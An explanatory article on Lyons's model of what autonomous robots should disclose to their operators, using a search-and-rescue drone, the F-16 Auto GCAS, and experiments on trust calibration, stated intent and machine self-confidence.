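# What a Robot Should Tell Its Operator: Intentional, Task, Analytical and Environmental Transparency

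## Why operators need to see into autonomous machines

In research on robots and other autonomous machines, transparency means showing an operator what a machine is for, what it is doing, how it reaches decisions and what its sensors pick up. An operator is anyone who supervises, directs or works beside the machine and may have to step in. The idea came from research on trust in automation, in which psychologists and engineers studied why people rely too much on some automatic systems and ignore others that would have helped them. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), written by a psychologist with the US Air Force, listed the kinds of information that an autonomous machine should give the people around it.

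One of Lyons's examples is a flying search-and-rescue robot. Suppose this drone stops over a field and hovers for ten minutes, and its remote supervisor has to decide whether it is working or broken. If the drone is checking a motionless person for signs of life, the job requires a long hover, and calling the drone off could lead to that person's death. If it should be returning to base, the same hover is a sign of a fault. The supervisor can't tell the two cases apart from the flight path, but could with one line of on-screen text naming the current step of the mission.

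### Supervising instead of steering

The supervisor in this example oversees the drone but does not fly it. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, calls this arrangement supervisory control: a person monitors an autonomous machine, takes in feedback and tells it what to do next. In 2013, most military drones still needed someone to steer them remotely, and Lyons expected their operators to eventually supervise several machines at once.

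Armed forces like the idea of one operator controlling several autonomous vehicles because it requires fewer people. But Bhaskara notes that an automated system needs more monitoring as it takes on more work, and that an operator in charge of several vehicles with different limits can lose track of events, grow complacent or lose manual skills.

Researchers use the term situation awareness for keeping track of events, which involves perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley distinguished these three parts in a 1995 theory, and the hovering drone shows why the distinction is useful. A map lets the supervisor perceive that the drone has stopped. To understand why it stopped, the supervisor must also know what the drone is trying to do, which even a better map would not show. Nor would it show what will end the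 hover, which the supervisor must know to anticipate the drone's next move.

However, reading a display adds to an operator's mental workload, the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, warn that irrelevant or excessive information can leave an operator more uncertain than before. The need for transparency therefore does not justify showing operators everything.

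### Trust, reliance and two ways of getting it wrong

Reliance is how the operator responds to the machine's action or advice, whether by accepting, checking or overriding it. Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, conclude from earlier experiments that people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but that trust influences reliance without determining it. A supervisor who doubts one drone may still let it continue because five others need attention.

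Trust calibration means matching trust in a machine to how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Suppose that of every 20 long hovers by a drone, 19 are real checks for signs of life and one is a fault. A supervisor who recalls the drone every time interrupts 19 good checks to catch one failure. This is disuse, which means ignoring a machine when it is right. A supervisor who never recalls the drone leaves it hovering when it is broken. This is misuse, which means relying on a machine when it is wrong. Knowing the average, 19 in 20, helps the supervisor choose between these two policies, but not tell whether the current hover is a fault. That takes information that distinguishes the bad hover from the good ones, and much of it has to come from the machine.

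Making a machine more reliable is evidently not enough to prevent disuse. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) gave 127 people a detection task, with and without a diagnostic aid, and varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid from person to person. They then compared each result with what the best possible use of the aid would have achieved. People consistently fell short, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is where the aid could have helped most.

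### Seeing into a machine and seeing through it

*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) briefly reviews the meanings of "transparent". In the more common sense, a system is transparent if people can see into it well enough to observe and predict its behaviour: what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Some engineers use the word for nearly the opposite property.

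The other meaning of transparency, used for teleoperation and wearable robots, is that the operator does not notice the machine. In teleoperation, a person continuously steers a distant robot. A teleoperated arm is transparent when it copies the operator's hand exactly and the operator perceives the remote scene as if present there, without feeling the equipment in between. Delays in the communication link disrupt this. An exoskeleton, a robotic frame that a person wears, is transparent when it follows the wearer's limbs without resistance the wearer can feel.

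Seeing through an interface works when the person makes all the decisions, because the equipment has none of its own to show. Once the machine decides where to fly or when to stop, an interface that hides the machine also hides those decisions. According to Alonso and de la Puente, operators who do almost everything themselves know how the work is going but have a heavy workload, while operators of highly autonomous systems do less but find the system harder to observe and predict. Lyons addresses highly autonomous systems, and from here on "transparency" means only seeing into the machine.

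Even in that sense, definitions of transparency differ. Lyons and Havig call it a method for establishing shared intent and shared awareness between person and machine, which makes it something a designer provides. Bhaskara calls it the operator's awareness of the machine's behaviour, reliability and intention, which a design may fail to produce. The difference matters when interpreting experiments, because a screen can display the drone's current step correctly while the supervisor is looking at another screen.

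### Three narrower ideas

Lyons did not start from nothing. He found three earlier notions of transparency, each with an experiment behind it.

The earliest study in print on reasons for error, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. With the help of an automated aid, the students judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had an explanation of why it might err.

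Lyons cites this as evidence that extra information helped people calibrate their trust. But Dzindolet and colleagues report that the explanation raised both trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted". An explanation meant to reduce disuse could therefore also cause misuse. One plausible reason is that people can know why an aid fails without knowing how often it fails. A student who learns that shadows can cause errors, for example, can explain away each mistake but still cannot tell whether to expect, say, five mistakes in a hundred or forty.

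Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, compared robots with more and less autonomy, with and without an explanation when the robot did something unexpected, and measured whom people blamed. According to Lyons, explanations led people to blame the robot more and others less, and the effect was greater when the robot had more autonomy. Lyons and Havig later described the result more narrowly, saying that the extra blame appeared only when people had been told the robot was highly autonomous.

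From this Lyons inferred that transparency will matter more as machines become more autonomous. He may well be right, but the experiment is weak evidence because it was about blame, which people assign after the event. A supervisor could blame the right party for a drone crash and still have stepped in too late to prevent it.

The third idea was to disclose reliability itself, and the experiment on it, published by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in 2009, comes closest to the supervisor's problem. Bryant (2009), who summarised the work for Canada's defence research agency, explains the device in *Combat Identification (15au)*. A unit on a soldier's rifle sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet sends back a reply. A reply means the target is a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend without a working transponder.

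How strongly a target's silence suggests an enemy depends on how often friendly transponders fail. In a simplified example with invented figures, 50 of 100 targets are enemies, who never reply, and 50 are friends. If 20% of the friends' transponders fail, 10 friends stay silent along with the 50 enemies, so 83% of silent targets (50 of 60) are enemies. If half the transponders fail, 25 friends stay silent and the figure drops to 67% (50 of 75). A soldier who assumes a 20% failure rate when the true rate is 50% will shoot too readily and kill some friends.

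The Canadian team built its measure of reliance on the same logic. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, describes a person's performance by two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person tells enemies from friends, and response bias is how readily the person shoots when unsure. The researchers derived both from the hit rate (how often people shot at enemies) and the false-alarm rate (how often they shot at friends). Given the mix of targets and the cost of each error, the theory also fixes the best possible bias. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, it is

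β = (probability of a friend ÷ probability of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy).

The soldier should shoot only if the visual evidence is more than β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. In the invented case, with both errors equally bad, β for a silent target is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 when few transponders fail and 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 when many do. When 0.5 is correct, a soldier who still uses 0.2 relies too much on the device's silence, and one who uses 0.8 relies on it too little. Researchers can therefore judge whether reliance is "appropriate" without depending on anyone's opinion of the aid.

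Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. The more reliable they believed it was, the more they trusted it, and the more they trusted it, the more they relied on it, but belief and reliance had no strong direct link. When the researchers told them the true reliability, both trust and reliance became appropriate. Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that disclosure can calibrate people's trust rather than merely reassure them. However, the experimenters knew the true figure, while a drone over unfamiliar ground can supply at best an estimate. A supervisor who believes a wrong estimate is no better off than the soldier with the wrong failure rate.

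### What Lyons proposed

Lyons complained that researchers had treated these pieces in isolation. An operator under pressure needs to know more than why the system last did something odd or how often it fails. He wrote from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research in Virginia, for a 2013 symposium on trust and autonomous systems. He was thinking of robots in hostile and complex places, perhaps with authority to use lethal force, under operators who each supervise several of them. He was also thinking of major aviation accidents that investigators had traced to crews who relied on technology too much or too little, and he found surprisingly little systematic guidance on how to prevent either error.

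Lyons claimed that a broader set of disclosures would help operators match their reliance to what the machine can do. His proposal was conceptual. He ran no experiment and argued from earlier studies and from examples such as the drone. He wrote, with suitable care, that the additional information "could add considerable value". He also advised readers to be wary of studies in which novices spend a short time with a robot, because people who know a system deeply may see it and rely on it quite differently. That caution applies to his own evidence, since the students who searched the Fort Sill slides had little experience with their aid.

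Lyons's proposal sorts the information into six groups, which he calls "models". Four concern the machine, and he calls these robot-to-human transparency. The intentional model covers why the machine exists, the rules it follows towards people and when it may override them. The task model covers its current task and goal, its progress, its capability and its errors. The analytical model covers the data and principles it uses to make decisions. The environment model covers what it perceives around it and how conditions limit it. The supervisor of the hovering drone needs the task model first, but would need a different one to understand, for example, an unexpected choice of search area.

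The remaining two models concern the people and are called robot-of-human transparency. The teamwork model shows who is responsible for which part of the work and how much autonomy the machine currently has. The human state model shows what the machine has detected about the operator's condition, such as overload, distress or fatigue. Bhaskara treats Lyons's scheme as one of two models of transparency in the literature, the other being the US Army's three-level SAT model of 2014. Of the two, only Lyons's has a separate category for the operator's condition, on the reasoning that a machine that may take over from an exhausted person should first tell that person what it has detected.

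## Why the machine acts: its purpose and rules of conduct

The intentional model is the part of Lyons's scheme that an operator can learn before the machine starts. It covers the machine's purpose, its rules for dealing with people, the order of priority among those rules, and the conditions for an override.

Suppose the designers of the search-and-rescue drone gave it three rules, in order of priority: never endanger people on the ground, never leave a living casualty before rescuers have the position, and obey the supervisor. The drone has found a living casualty, but the radio link is poor and the position has not gone through. The supervisor orders the drone home, and it stays where it is. A supervisor who knows that the second rule outranks the third will wait or look for another way to get the position out, while one who doesn't may well conclude that the drone is broken and send the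 rescuers somewhere else.

A display of the drone's current goal would not show whether the order failed to arrive or a rule blocked it. In either case, the display might accurately read "sending position". Goals change several times during a mission, while the purpose and rules stay the same. Lyons makes this distinction less clear by also using "intent" for current goals.

### Purpose, rules and priorities

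Lyons gives customer service, care of the elderly and medical advice as examples of a robot's purpose. He argues that people who know a robot's purpose can put its actions in context. This matters, he says, because one robot may deal with several people who know different amounts about it. For example, a rescuer and an injured walker both meet the drone, but only the rescuer has had training with it.

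Lyons wants designers to state the rules as broad categories of behaviour, perhaps like the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under those laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The ranking determines in advance which rule applies when two conflict. Lyons compares knowing a robot's rules with knowing a person's moral character, which helps others judge quickly how to work with that person. He also says that operators should first understand that an override is possible, and then why and when it might happen.

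Lyons and Havig add that an operator who knows which ethical principles a military robot follows can use that knowledge to decide how much initiative to give it in the first place. They argue similarly that people need to know a self-driving car's "driving etiquette" in heavy traffic, in bad weather or on streets full of pedestrians.

### A system that takes the controls from the pilot

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is designed to override the pilot. It addresses one kind of accident, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has become disoriented or blacked out under high acceleration. Warning systems can't help an unconscious pilot, and some pilots switched them off because of false alarms.

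Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe what Auto GCAS does. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects the flight path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it takes control at the last second, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

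*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three rules that guided the system's design, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collision with the ground. The third rule is the system's purpose, but the other two take priority over it.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of the technology, explains that an automatic manoeuvre based on bad data could fly the aircraft into the ground, and that pilots switch off equipment that constantly interferes. To guard against bad data, the system disables itself and leaves the flying to the pilot if, for example, it cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors.

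Asimov's first law puts harming someone and failing to save someone on the same level. Auto GCAS ranks avoiding harm as its first priority and saving someone as its last. A pilot who knew only that the system's purpose is to prevent crashes would expect it to step in whenever a crash looked possible. Knowing the ranking, the pilot would expect it to do nothing in doubtful cases, and so would have a reason to keep flying carefully.

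"Do not impede" is too vague to program, so in 1997 the development team ran flight tests to quantify it. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. According to Niedober and colleagues, the tests led to a rule that an automatic recovery counts as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

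Earlier efforts had used distance above the ground. A simplified example with invented speeds shows why time works better. A jet descending over flat ground at 150 metres per second that starts its recovery 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment will clear the ground by 225 metres. At 20 metres per second, the same 1.5 seconds will clear it by 30 metres. If designers required 225 metres in every case, the system would take control more than 11 seconds early in the gentle descent, when the pilot could see that nothing was wrong.

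The limit also restricts how much protection the system can offer. The allowance for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the predicted recovery has to fit within the same 1.5 seconds. If those errors required two seconds, the ranking implies that the designers should accept less protection rather than let the system interfere too early.

### What pilots see, and why they came to trust it

Pilots can also anticipate a takeover from two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, that appear on the head-up display, the transparent screen in their forward view. The chevrons move together as the aircraft approaches a possible collision, but they don't show why the system sometimes won't act. To understand that, pilots have to know the rules beforehand, so Lyons expected operators to learn the intentional model largely through training.

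Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so its value depends on whether they accept it. In Wright-Patterson AFB's article *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons recalled that pilots "did not really like" the idea at first. To find out what changed their minds, Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 minutes to an hour each.

These pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work in tests, where it approached its design target of preventing 98% of such crashes. They said the chevrons helped them anticipate its behaviour, and they liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their training.

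Only the chevrons are a form of transparency in Lyons's sense. The other reasons concern how the system behaves, and no amount of disclosure would have made up for a system that repeatedly took control without cause. The interviews also cannot isolate the effect of the chevrons, because no comparison group flew without them. They support the more modest claim that experienced pilots found advance notice of an override useful.

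Niedober and colleagues asked pilots and engineers for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto GCAS, on a ten-step scale. At the top step, the computer decides whether to tell the human anything at all. Most chose step seven (65% of the pilots and 80% of the engineers), at which the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did.

The test pilots were an unusual group because they had extensive experience with the system and some professional stake in it, but front-line pilots seem to have reached a similar view. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that F-16 pilots interviewed in the first year of the study generally received the system well, although some factors lowered their trust. The system's record since then supports their view. According to the FAA VAIL Project,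 F-16s had no accident of this kind in the more than eight years after the Air Force installed it.

The system's good record also creates a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes it will always save the aircraft may fly more aggressively and use the system as a combat tool. The chevrons could make this worse by helping a pilot skim the ground, since they show how close the aircraft is to an automatic rescue. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did before they had the system. Advance notice of an override does not discourage this misuse, but knowing the ranking might, because it gives the pilot specific reasons why the system may not intervene.

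### Conveying intent through looks, manners and words

Auto GCAS took three decades to develop. Its users are professionals with extensive training, but many robots will meet people with no training. Lyons and Havig proposed several ways a robot could convey its intent to such people, starting with its appearance.

They cite an experiment by Eyssel and Hegel in which people judged short-haired robots better suited to security work and repairs, and long-haired robots better suited to caregiving. They advise matching appearance to function as closely as possible. A security robot, for instance, might deter intruders by its size or a visible weapon. This can work by exploiting stereotypes, but at best it conveys the robot's purpose, and people can't tell from its size under what conditions it will use force.

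A robot's body may not make even its purpose clear. *Designing Man's New Best Friend*, a 2022 study of dog-like robots, recalls the reception of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Online audiences praised its dancing, while New York residents were concerned when it was used for street surveillance. Its body was much the same in both cases, and people reacted to its use. Lyons had already noted that some machines lack a body suited to conveying their purpose, including automated systems inside cars and robots that people deal with only through a screen.

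Lyons and Havig next suggest social cues. A robot's gaze can show which person it is attending to, and its manner can be patient or pressing. They also discuss a display of guilt, which would indicate that the robot had registered that it had gone against what the person wanted. However, people tend to infer intentions from such displays, and Lyons and Havig warn designers that these inferences may not match what the robot will do.

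These cues can leave out important information. In the video shown to participants in *Trusting Robocop*, a study of trust in an autonomous security robot, the robot checks visitors' badges and communicates by voice, on-screen text and arm movements. It lets two visitors through but turns the third man away. He looks confused and comes closer, the robot issues a final warning, and he comes closer still to try his badge again. Despite the robot's voice, text and gestures, he apparently doesn't know the rule that would help him most, which is what this robot does to people who keep approaching after a final warning.

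Wording seems a more promising way to convey a rule, but Lyons and Havig also wanted it to convey goodwill. They suggest that a robot recommending a change of plan could say that the recommendation "is in your best interests based on my assessment of your goals". They draw on research showing that trust between people depends on whether the other person seems competent, honest and well-meaning. If people judge robots the same way, a robot that expresses goodwill should gain trust.

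### Experiments on stated intent

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes a 2020 study by Panganiban and colleagues. Participants flew with an automated wingman, a machine pilot in the same formation, whose job was to counter enemy surface-to-air missiles. They reported a lower mental workload when the wingman communicated that it intended to support them and correct their errors.

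A lower workload is welcome if the wingman behaves as promised. But the participants only had to monitor it and never had to decide whether to override it, so the result cannot show whether they relied on it appropriately. People who believe that a partner will catch their mistakes may work with less effort because they have stopped checking, and this experiment could not distinguish that from a real benefit.

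Also in 2020, Guznov, Lyons and colleagues had participants supervise a distant ground robot that sent them text messages. They varied how much information the messages contained and, separately, whether the messages used "We" statements to present robot and human as one team. More information had both benefits and drawbacks. The team wording did not help, and the researchers thought it might have done harm. This result is awkward for Lyons and Havig's proposal because the "We" statements were a direct attempt to express shared intent in words, and Lyons was himself one of the researchers.

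How a robot phrases its messages may matter less than how busy its operator is. For a 2022 US Army report, Wright, Lakhmani and Chen had 32 participants work with a robot teammate to seal off and search a simulated area. They compared directive and nondirective communication styles under high and low task load. Task load affected people's performance more than style did, although style made some difference to response times and workload. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed small effects, but it gives no reason to expect much from a change of tone when an operator is already busy.

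The case for a robot telling its operators why it departs from a plan is better supported. Lyons and Havig thought this might be the most important intent to share in military use. Their example is robots that search for survivors after a tsunami or typhoon and must be free to leave their planned routes. When a robot leaves its route, its operators need to know quickly why it did so and what the consequences are, or they may override it and send it away from the people it was heading for.

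*The Journey or the Destination* (2024) tested how trust in a robot responds to such a departure. People's trust fell after the robot left its route when it gave them little information, but stayed stable when it gave them more, and they did not report a higher workload with the added information. A designer would want this result if the deviation was sensible. If a fault had caused it, trust should have fallen, and an explanation that kept trust stable would have concealed the problem.

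### Trust that a statement has not earned

A machine can display the wingman's promise or the phrase about "your best interests" whether or not it is true. A human adviser who makes such a claim falsely could lose their reputation or job, or be sued. The robot faces none of these consequences, and its manufacturer has good reason to include the claim. An operator who believes it may trust the robot more without any evidence that the robot deserves it.

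Suppose 70 of 100 robot models put their operators' interests first, but all 100 display the same sentence assuring operators that they do. An operator who reads it learns nothing about which kind of robot it is, because the chance that it is a good one is still 70%. Now suppose the manufacturers instead state a specific rule, such as "the robot hands over control within one second of a request", and an independent laboratory tests it. If 90% of the good models and 20% of the bad ones pass, that leaves 63 good models and 6 bad ones, so a robot that passed has a 91% chance of being good.

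The evidence is mixed on how often people believe empty reassurance. The team wording in Guznov and colleagues' experiment was ineffective, which suggests that friendly phrases may not build much trust. But the wingman's promise lowered people's workload, and in the experiments with slides of Fort Sill, explaining an aid's errors increased trust even when the aid did not deserve it. Specific, plausible statements may well be more persuasive than warm ones, and so more dangerous when they are wrong.

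Lyons would reply that transparency should produce calibrated trust, not simply more of it, which is the stated aim of his model. But this reply only defends statements that can lower trust as well as raise it. "The system disables itself when it cannot verify its sensors" can do both, because it tells the pilot when the system won't help. "In your best interests" can't, since the words are the same whether the advice is good or terrible. Lyons and Havig's suggestion is therefore hard to reconcile with the purpose of Lyons's model.

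A statement of intent can be checked only if it names behaviour that someone could observe and find missing. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) shows how to turn a slogan into such a statement by making each of the three ranked rules something engineers can test. The report, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, proposes a way to approve the technology for small civilian aircraft.

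Here, "do no harm" means that the system must not create a risk of collision where none existed. "Do not interfere" covers nuisance alerts, which are inappropriate or unnecessary even though the system is working as designed. An alert that could become dangerous unless the pilot stepped in no longer counts as a nuisance. "Prevent collisions" requires minimally sufficient clearance above the terrain. The project tested an experimental system for 61.3 flight hours. The system avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

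LeClair and colleagues also concede that every safety system of this kind has some probability of causing harm, so "do no harm" is not literally true of any of them. A pilot who takes it as a guarantee will trust the system too much. An estimate of how often the system makes things worse would be more useful. Because the system can cause harm, the report also requires that the pilot be able to disconnect it and take manual control immediately.

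Most operators cannot run such tests themselves. The engineers and test pilots who worked on Auto GCAS had what Niedober and colleagues call "healthy skepticism", meaning they withheld trust until the data justified it. An ordinary supervisor can be sceptical in this way only by relying on other people's tests, so the stated rules need to come with the test results.

Supervisors could do some of the checking themselves if the search-and-rescue drone logged each order it disregarded, the rule that blocked the order and what happened next. Suppose the drone stayed where it was 20 times in a season under the rule about living casualties, and rescuers found a living person 18 of those times. A supervisor with a real record like this would know how much weight to give the rule the next time the drone did not return when ordered.

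## What the machine is doing: goals, progress, capability and errors

A machine's task model changes from minute to minute, unlike its rules of conduct. Lyons included five elements in the model, and the table gives an invented example of each for the search-and-rescue drone.

| Element | What the drone might display | What it needs in order to report this |
|---|---|---|
| Shared task | The list of steps in the mission | A breakdown of the task that the operator also knows |
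| Current goal | "Checking a person for signs of life" | A record of which step is active |
| Progress | "6 of 8 sensor sweeps done" | A test for when a step is complete, and a measure of what remains |
| Capability | "Detects about half of victims in this terrain" | An estimate of its own competence in these conditions |
| Errors | "Sweep 4 failed, repeating it" | A comparison of what each action should have done with what happened |

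The first two elements are fairly easy to supply because designers can write the list of steps in advance, and the software already tracks which one it is executing. The other three require the machine to assess its own work, and most of the problems with the task model come from this requirement.

### Seven steps and one hover

Lyons divides a rescue mission into seven steps: identify the location of the emergency, calculate the best route, travel there, search for victims, check them for signs of life, notify emergency personnel, and return to base. He admits that this simplifies a highly complex job, but even a simple list helps the supervisor judge the drone's behaviour. A ten-minute hover is normal while the drone is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault while it is travelling to the emergency or returning to base. During the search, the drone may be hovering to look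 through a gap in the trees or because it has lost its search pattern.

The drone's list of steps is useful only if the supervisor has the same list in mind. Suppose the supervisor assumes the drone will radio as soon as it spots a body, but the drone's list has it check for signs of life first. The supervisor will take ten minutes of radio silence to mean that the drone has found no one. Even an accurate label for the current step might not correct this mistake, because the supervisor is wrong about the order of the steps.

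Naming the step can also hide a fault. If a sensor jams during the check for signs of life, the software may never register that the step is complete, and the screen will keep showing "checking for signs of life" until the battery runs out. A supervisor who has learned that long hovers are normal in this step will leave the drone alone. A count of completed sensor sweeps would expose the problem because it would stop rising.

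Progress is therefore worth reporting separately from the goal, but it is much easier to measure for some steps than for others. The drone has finished travelling when its satellite position matches the destination. While searching, it can measure how much of the area it has photographed, but not what share of the victims it has found, because the total is unknown. A supervisor could easily read "Search 100% complete" to mean that every victim has been found, when it means only that the whole area has been photographed.

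Lyons thought that a robot able to identify its own mistakes would greatly help operators calibrate their reliance on it. Bhaskara restates this as the machine's "tendency for errors", but a tendency is an average that engineers can work out from past missions. Such an average resembles the explanations that Dzindolet and colleagues gave their students. The drone, however, can recognise that sweep 4 has just failed only if it checks that sweep's result.

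### What happens when a robot shows its goal

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested the effect of displaying a goal. Their 25 participants steered a robot arm with a game controller, and software helped by guessing which object each person was reaching for. The arm's movement was a blend of the two:

u = (1 − α) × u<sub>h</sub> + α × u<sub>r</sub>

Here u<sub>h</sub> is the person's command, u<sub>r</sub> is the software's command for reaching the object it has guessed, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the software's confidence. If α is 0.7 and the guess is wrong, 70% of the command pulls the arm towards the wrong object. The person feels the arm resisting but can't tell from its motion which object the software has guessed.

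Participants placed groceries on a two-level shelf and sorted recycling from a cluttered table. They did each task without assistance, with assistance but no feedback, and with assistance plus each of four kinds of feedback. The simpler visual display drew a box around the object the software had guessed. The more detailed one drew boxes around all the candidates and showed the software's confidence in each. Two spoken versions gave similar information.

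All four kinds of feedback improved alignment, the share of time in which the software's guess matched the object the task called for. The richer displays did no better on this measure than the simple ones. Feedback also reduced what the researchers call corrective inputs, which they measured indirectly by counting how often the software changed its guess. They reasoned that the software and the scene were the same in every condition, so any difference must come from how people moved the joystick. The rise in alignment suggests that the guess did not change less often merely because people gave up and let the arm go to the wrong object, which should have lowered alignment.

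Trust followed a different pattern, rising significantly only with the single box in the cluttered sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In the shelving task, 52% of participants preferred the display with all the confidence figures, but in the sorting task only 16% did, while 48% preferred the single box. One participant who had liked the figures in the shelving task said of sorting, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

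This is good evidence for showing the goal without the full range of alternatives, at least when the operator is busy. It applies less well to a supervisor of drones. The goal on the screen was the software's guess at what the participant wanted to do, so the participant knew immediately whether it was right and could correct it by nudging the joystick. A supervisor who reads "checking for signs of life" has no such knowledge to check it against.

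### What "no signs of life" is worth

The right response to a machine's report can depend on how capable the machine is at the task. In Lyons's example, the drone warns its human teammate that the search area is mountainous and that its sensors detect signs of life less reliably there. The teammate could then send a different aircraft or a human search party, or let the drone continue and treat its results with more caution.

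Invented figures show how much difference the warning makes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a victim is present in a search area, and that the drone reports signs of life in 5% of areas where nobody is present. Over open ground it detects 90% of victims, and in the mountains it detects 50%. If p is the chance of a victim beforehand, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that a victim is there after a report of "no signs of life" is

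p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Over open ground this is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.665), or about 4%. In the mountains it is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.665), or about 18%.

To see the same result in counts, suppose the drone searches 1,000 areas, 300 of which contain victims. It correctly reports "no signs of life" in 665 of the 700 empty areas. If the areas are open ground, it also gives that report in 30 areas with victims, so 30 of its 695 "no signs of life" reports are wrong. If they are mountainous, it does so in 150, so 150 of 815 are wrong.

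Suppose the supervisor has one ground team, and the next area on the list has a 10% chance of containing a victim. After a negative report over open ground, the team should move on, because the area just searched has only a 4% chance. After the same report in the mountains, the team should search the area the drone has just left, because a victim is more likely to be there than in the next area. A supervisor who doesn't know that the drone's detection rate is lower in the mountains will send the team to the wrong area.

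The warning matters much less when the drone does find something, because a low detection rate mainly weakens negative reports. A report of signs of life means an 89% chance of a victim over open ground and an 81% chance in the mountains, and the supervisor would send help in either case. After a negative report, a second pass would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two negative reports in the mountains would then lower the chance of a victim to about 11%. But a rock that hid someone from the sensor on the first pass will probably hide them on the second.

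### Telling operators what each drone can do

In *Management of multiple heterogeneous unmanned aerial vehicles through capability transparency* (2016), Ting Chen, a doctoral researcher at Queensland University of Technology, studied how to convey capability to a person managing several drones of different kinds. The research drew on trials in Australia and France and was intended for missions such as search and rescue.

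In the experiments van de Merwe and colleagues describe, participants had to steer drones away from hazards by hand and mark items of interest at the target area. One display showed a drone's previous, present and projected flight path. Another approach used text messages, such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path." An operator who reads this knows to take over altitude and speed while the drone follows its path.

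*The effect of autonomy transparency in human-robot interactions*, a preliminary study from 2014, found that people had a lower workload and better situation awareness when they could see what the drones were able to do by themselves. In a later experiment, the text messages had the same two effects, and operators also performed better and rated the drones as more competent, predictable and reliable. The lower workload is encouraging, since extra information could easily have raised it. Perhaps the operators no longer had to work out which drone needed help.

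These studies support telling operators which functions a drone can perform. They provide less evidence for telling operators how well it performs them. "I can follow my flight path" is a yes-or-no statement, but the supervisor in the mountains needs to know whether the detection rate is 90% or 50%. The flight-path display also combines capability with plans and progress, so its benefit may have come from any of the three.

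### Robots that estimate their own competence

A machine needs some basis for reporting a figure such as 50%, and one possible basis is its own record. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) describes a system that builds structures from bricks and uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how often each step fails. Its planner could then add a camera check before the risky steps and skip it for the safe ones, although for now the researchers make these changes by hand. The method suits a robot that repeats the same steps many times, whereas a drone flying over unfamiliar mountains has no such log.

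A robot also needs accurate information about its own body. In *iAm.md* (2026), an AI agent wrote and revised the code that a robot used to judge whether it could carry out a request. With a document describing the robot's configuration, the agent completed the task in about 50 minutes and succeeded in 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp an object. Without the document, it failed all 19 grasps and ran out of time at 110 minutes. This was one comparison on one task, so the exact figures mean little, but it suggests that much of a robot's competence depends on facts that its designers know and may never have given it.

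A third approach is to predict the outcome before starting. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2024) presents factorized machine self-confidence, a method that breaks a machine's confidence in its own decisions into separate components. One component, outcome assessment, is the machine's confidence that the result will meet the user's expectations. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) tested this component with people who could either control a robot themselves or let it act autonomously. Participants took more control when the robot reported low confidence and left more to the robot when it reported high confidence. They had fewer task failures with these reports than without them, and their trust rose slightly.

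That is close to what Lyons hoped for, since people changed what they did as well as how they felt. But the robot made its estimate before the task began, and the researchers warn that such estimates can quickly go out of date in longer or more complex work. A drone that estimated its detection rate at take-off, over open ground, would have to revise it when it reached the mountains, or the supervisor would rely on the 4% figure when the real one was 18%.

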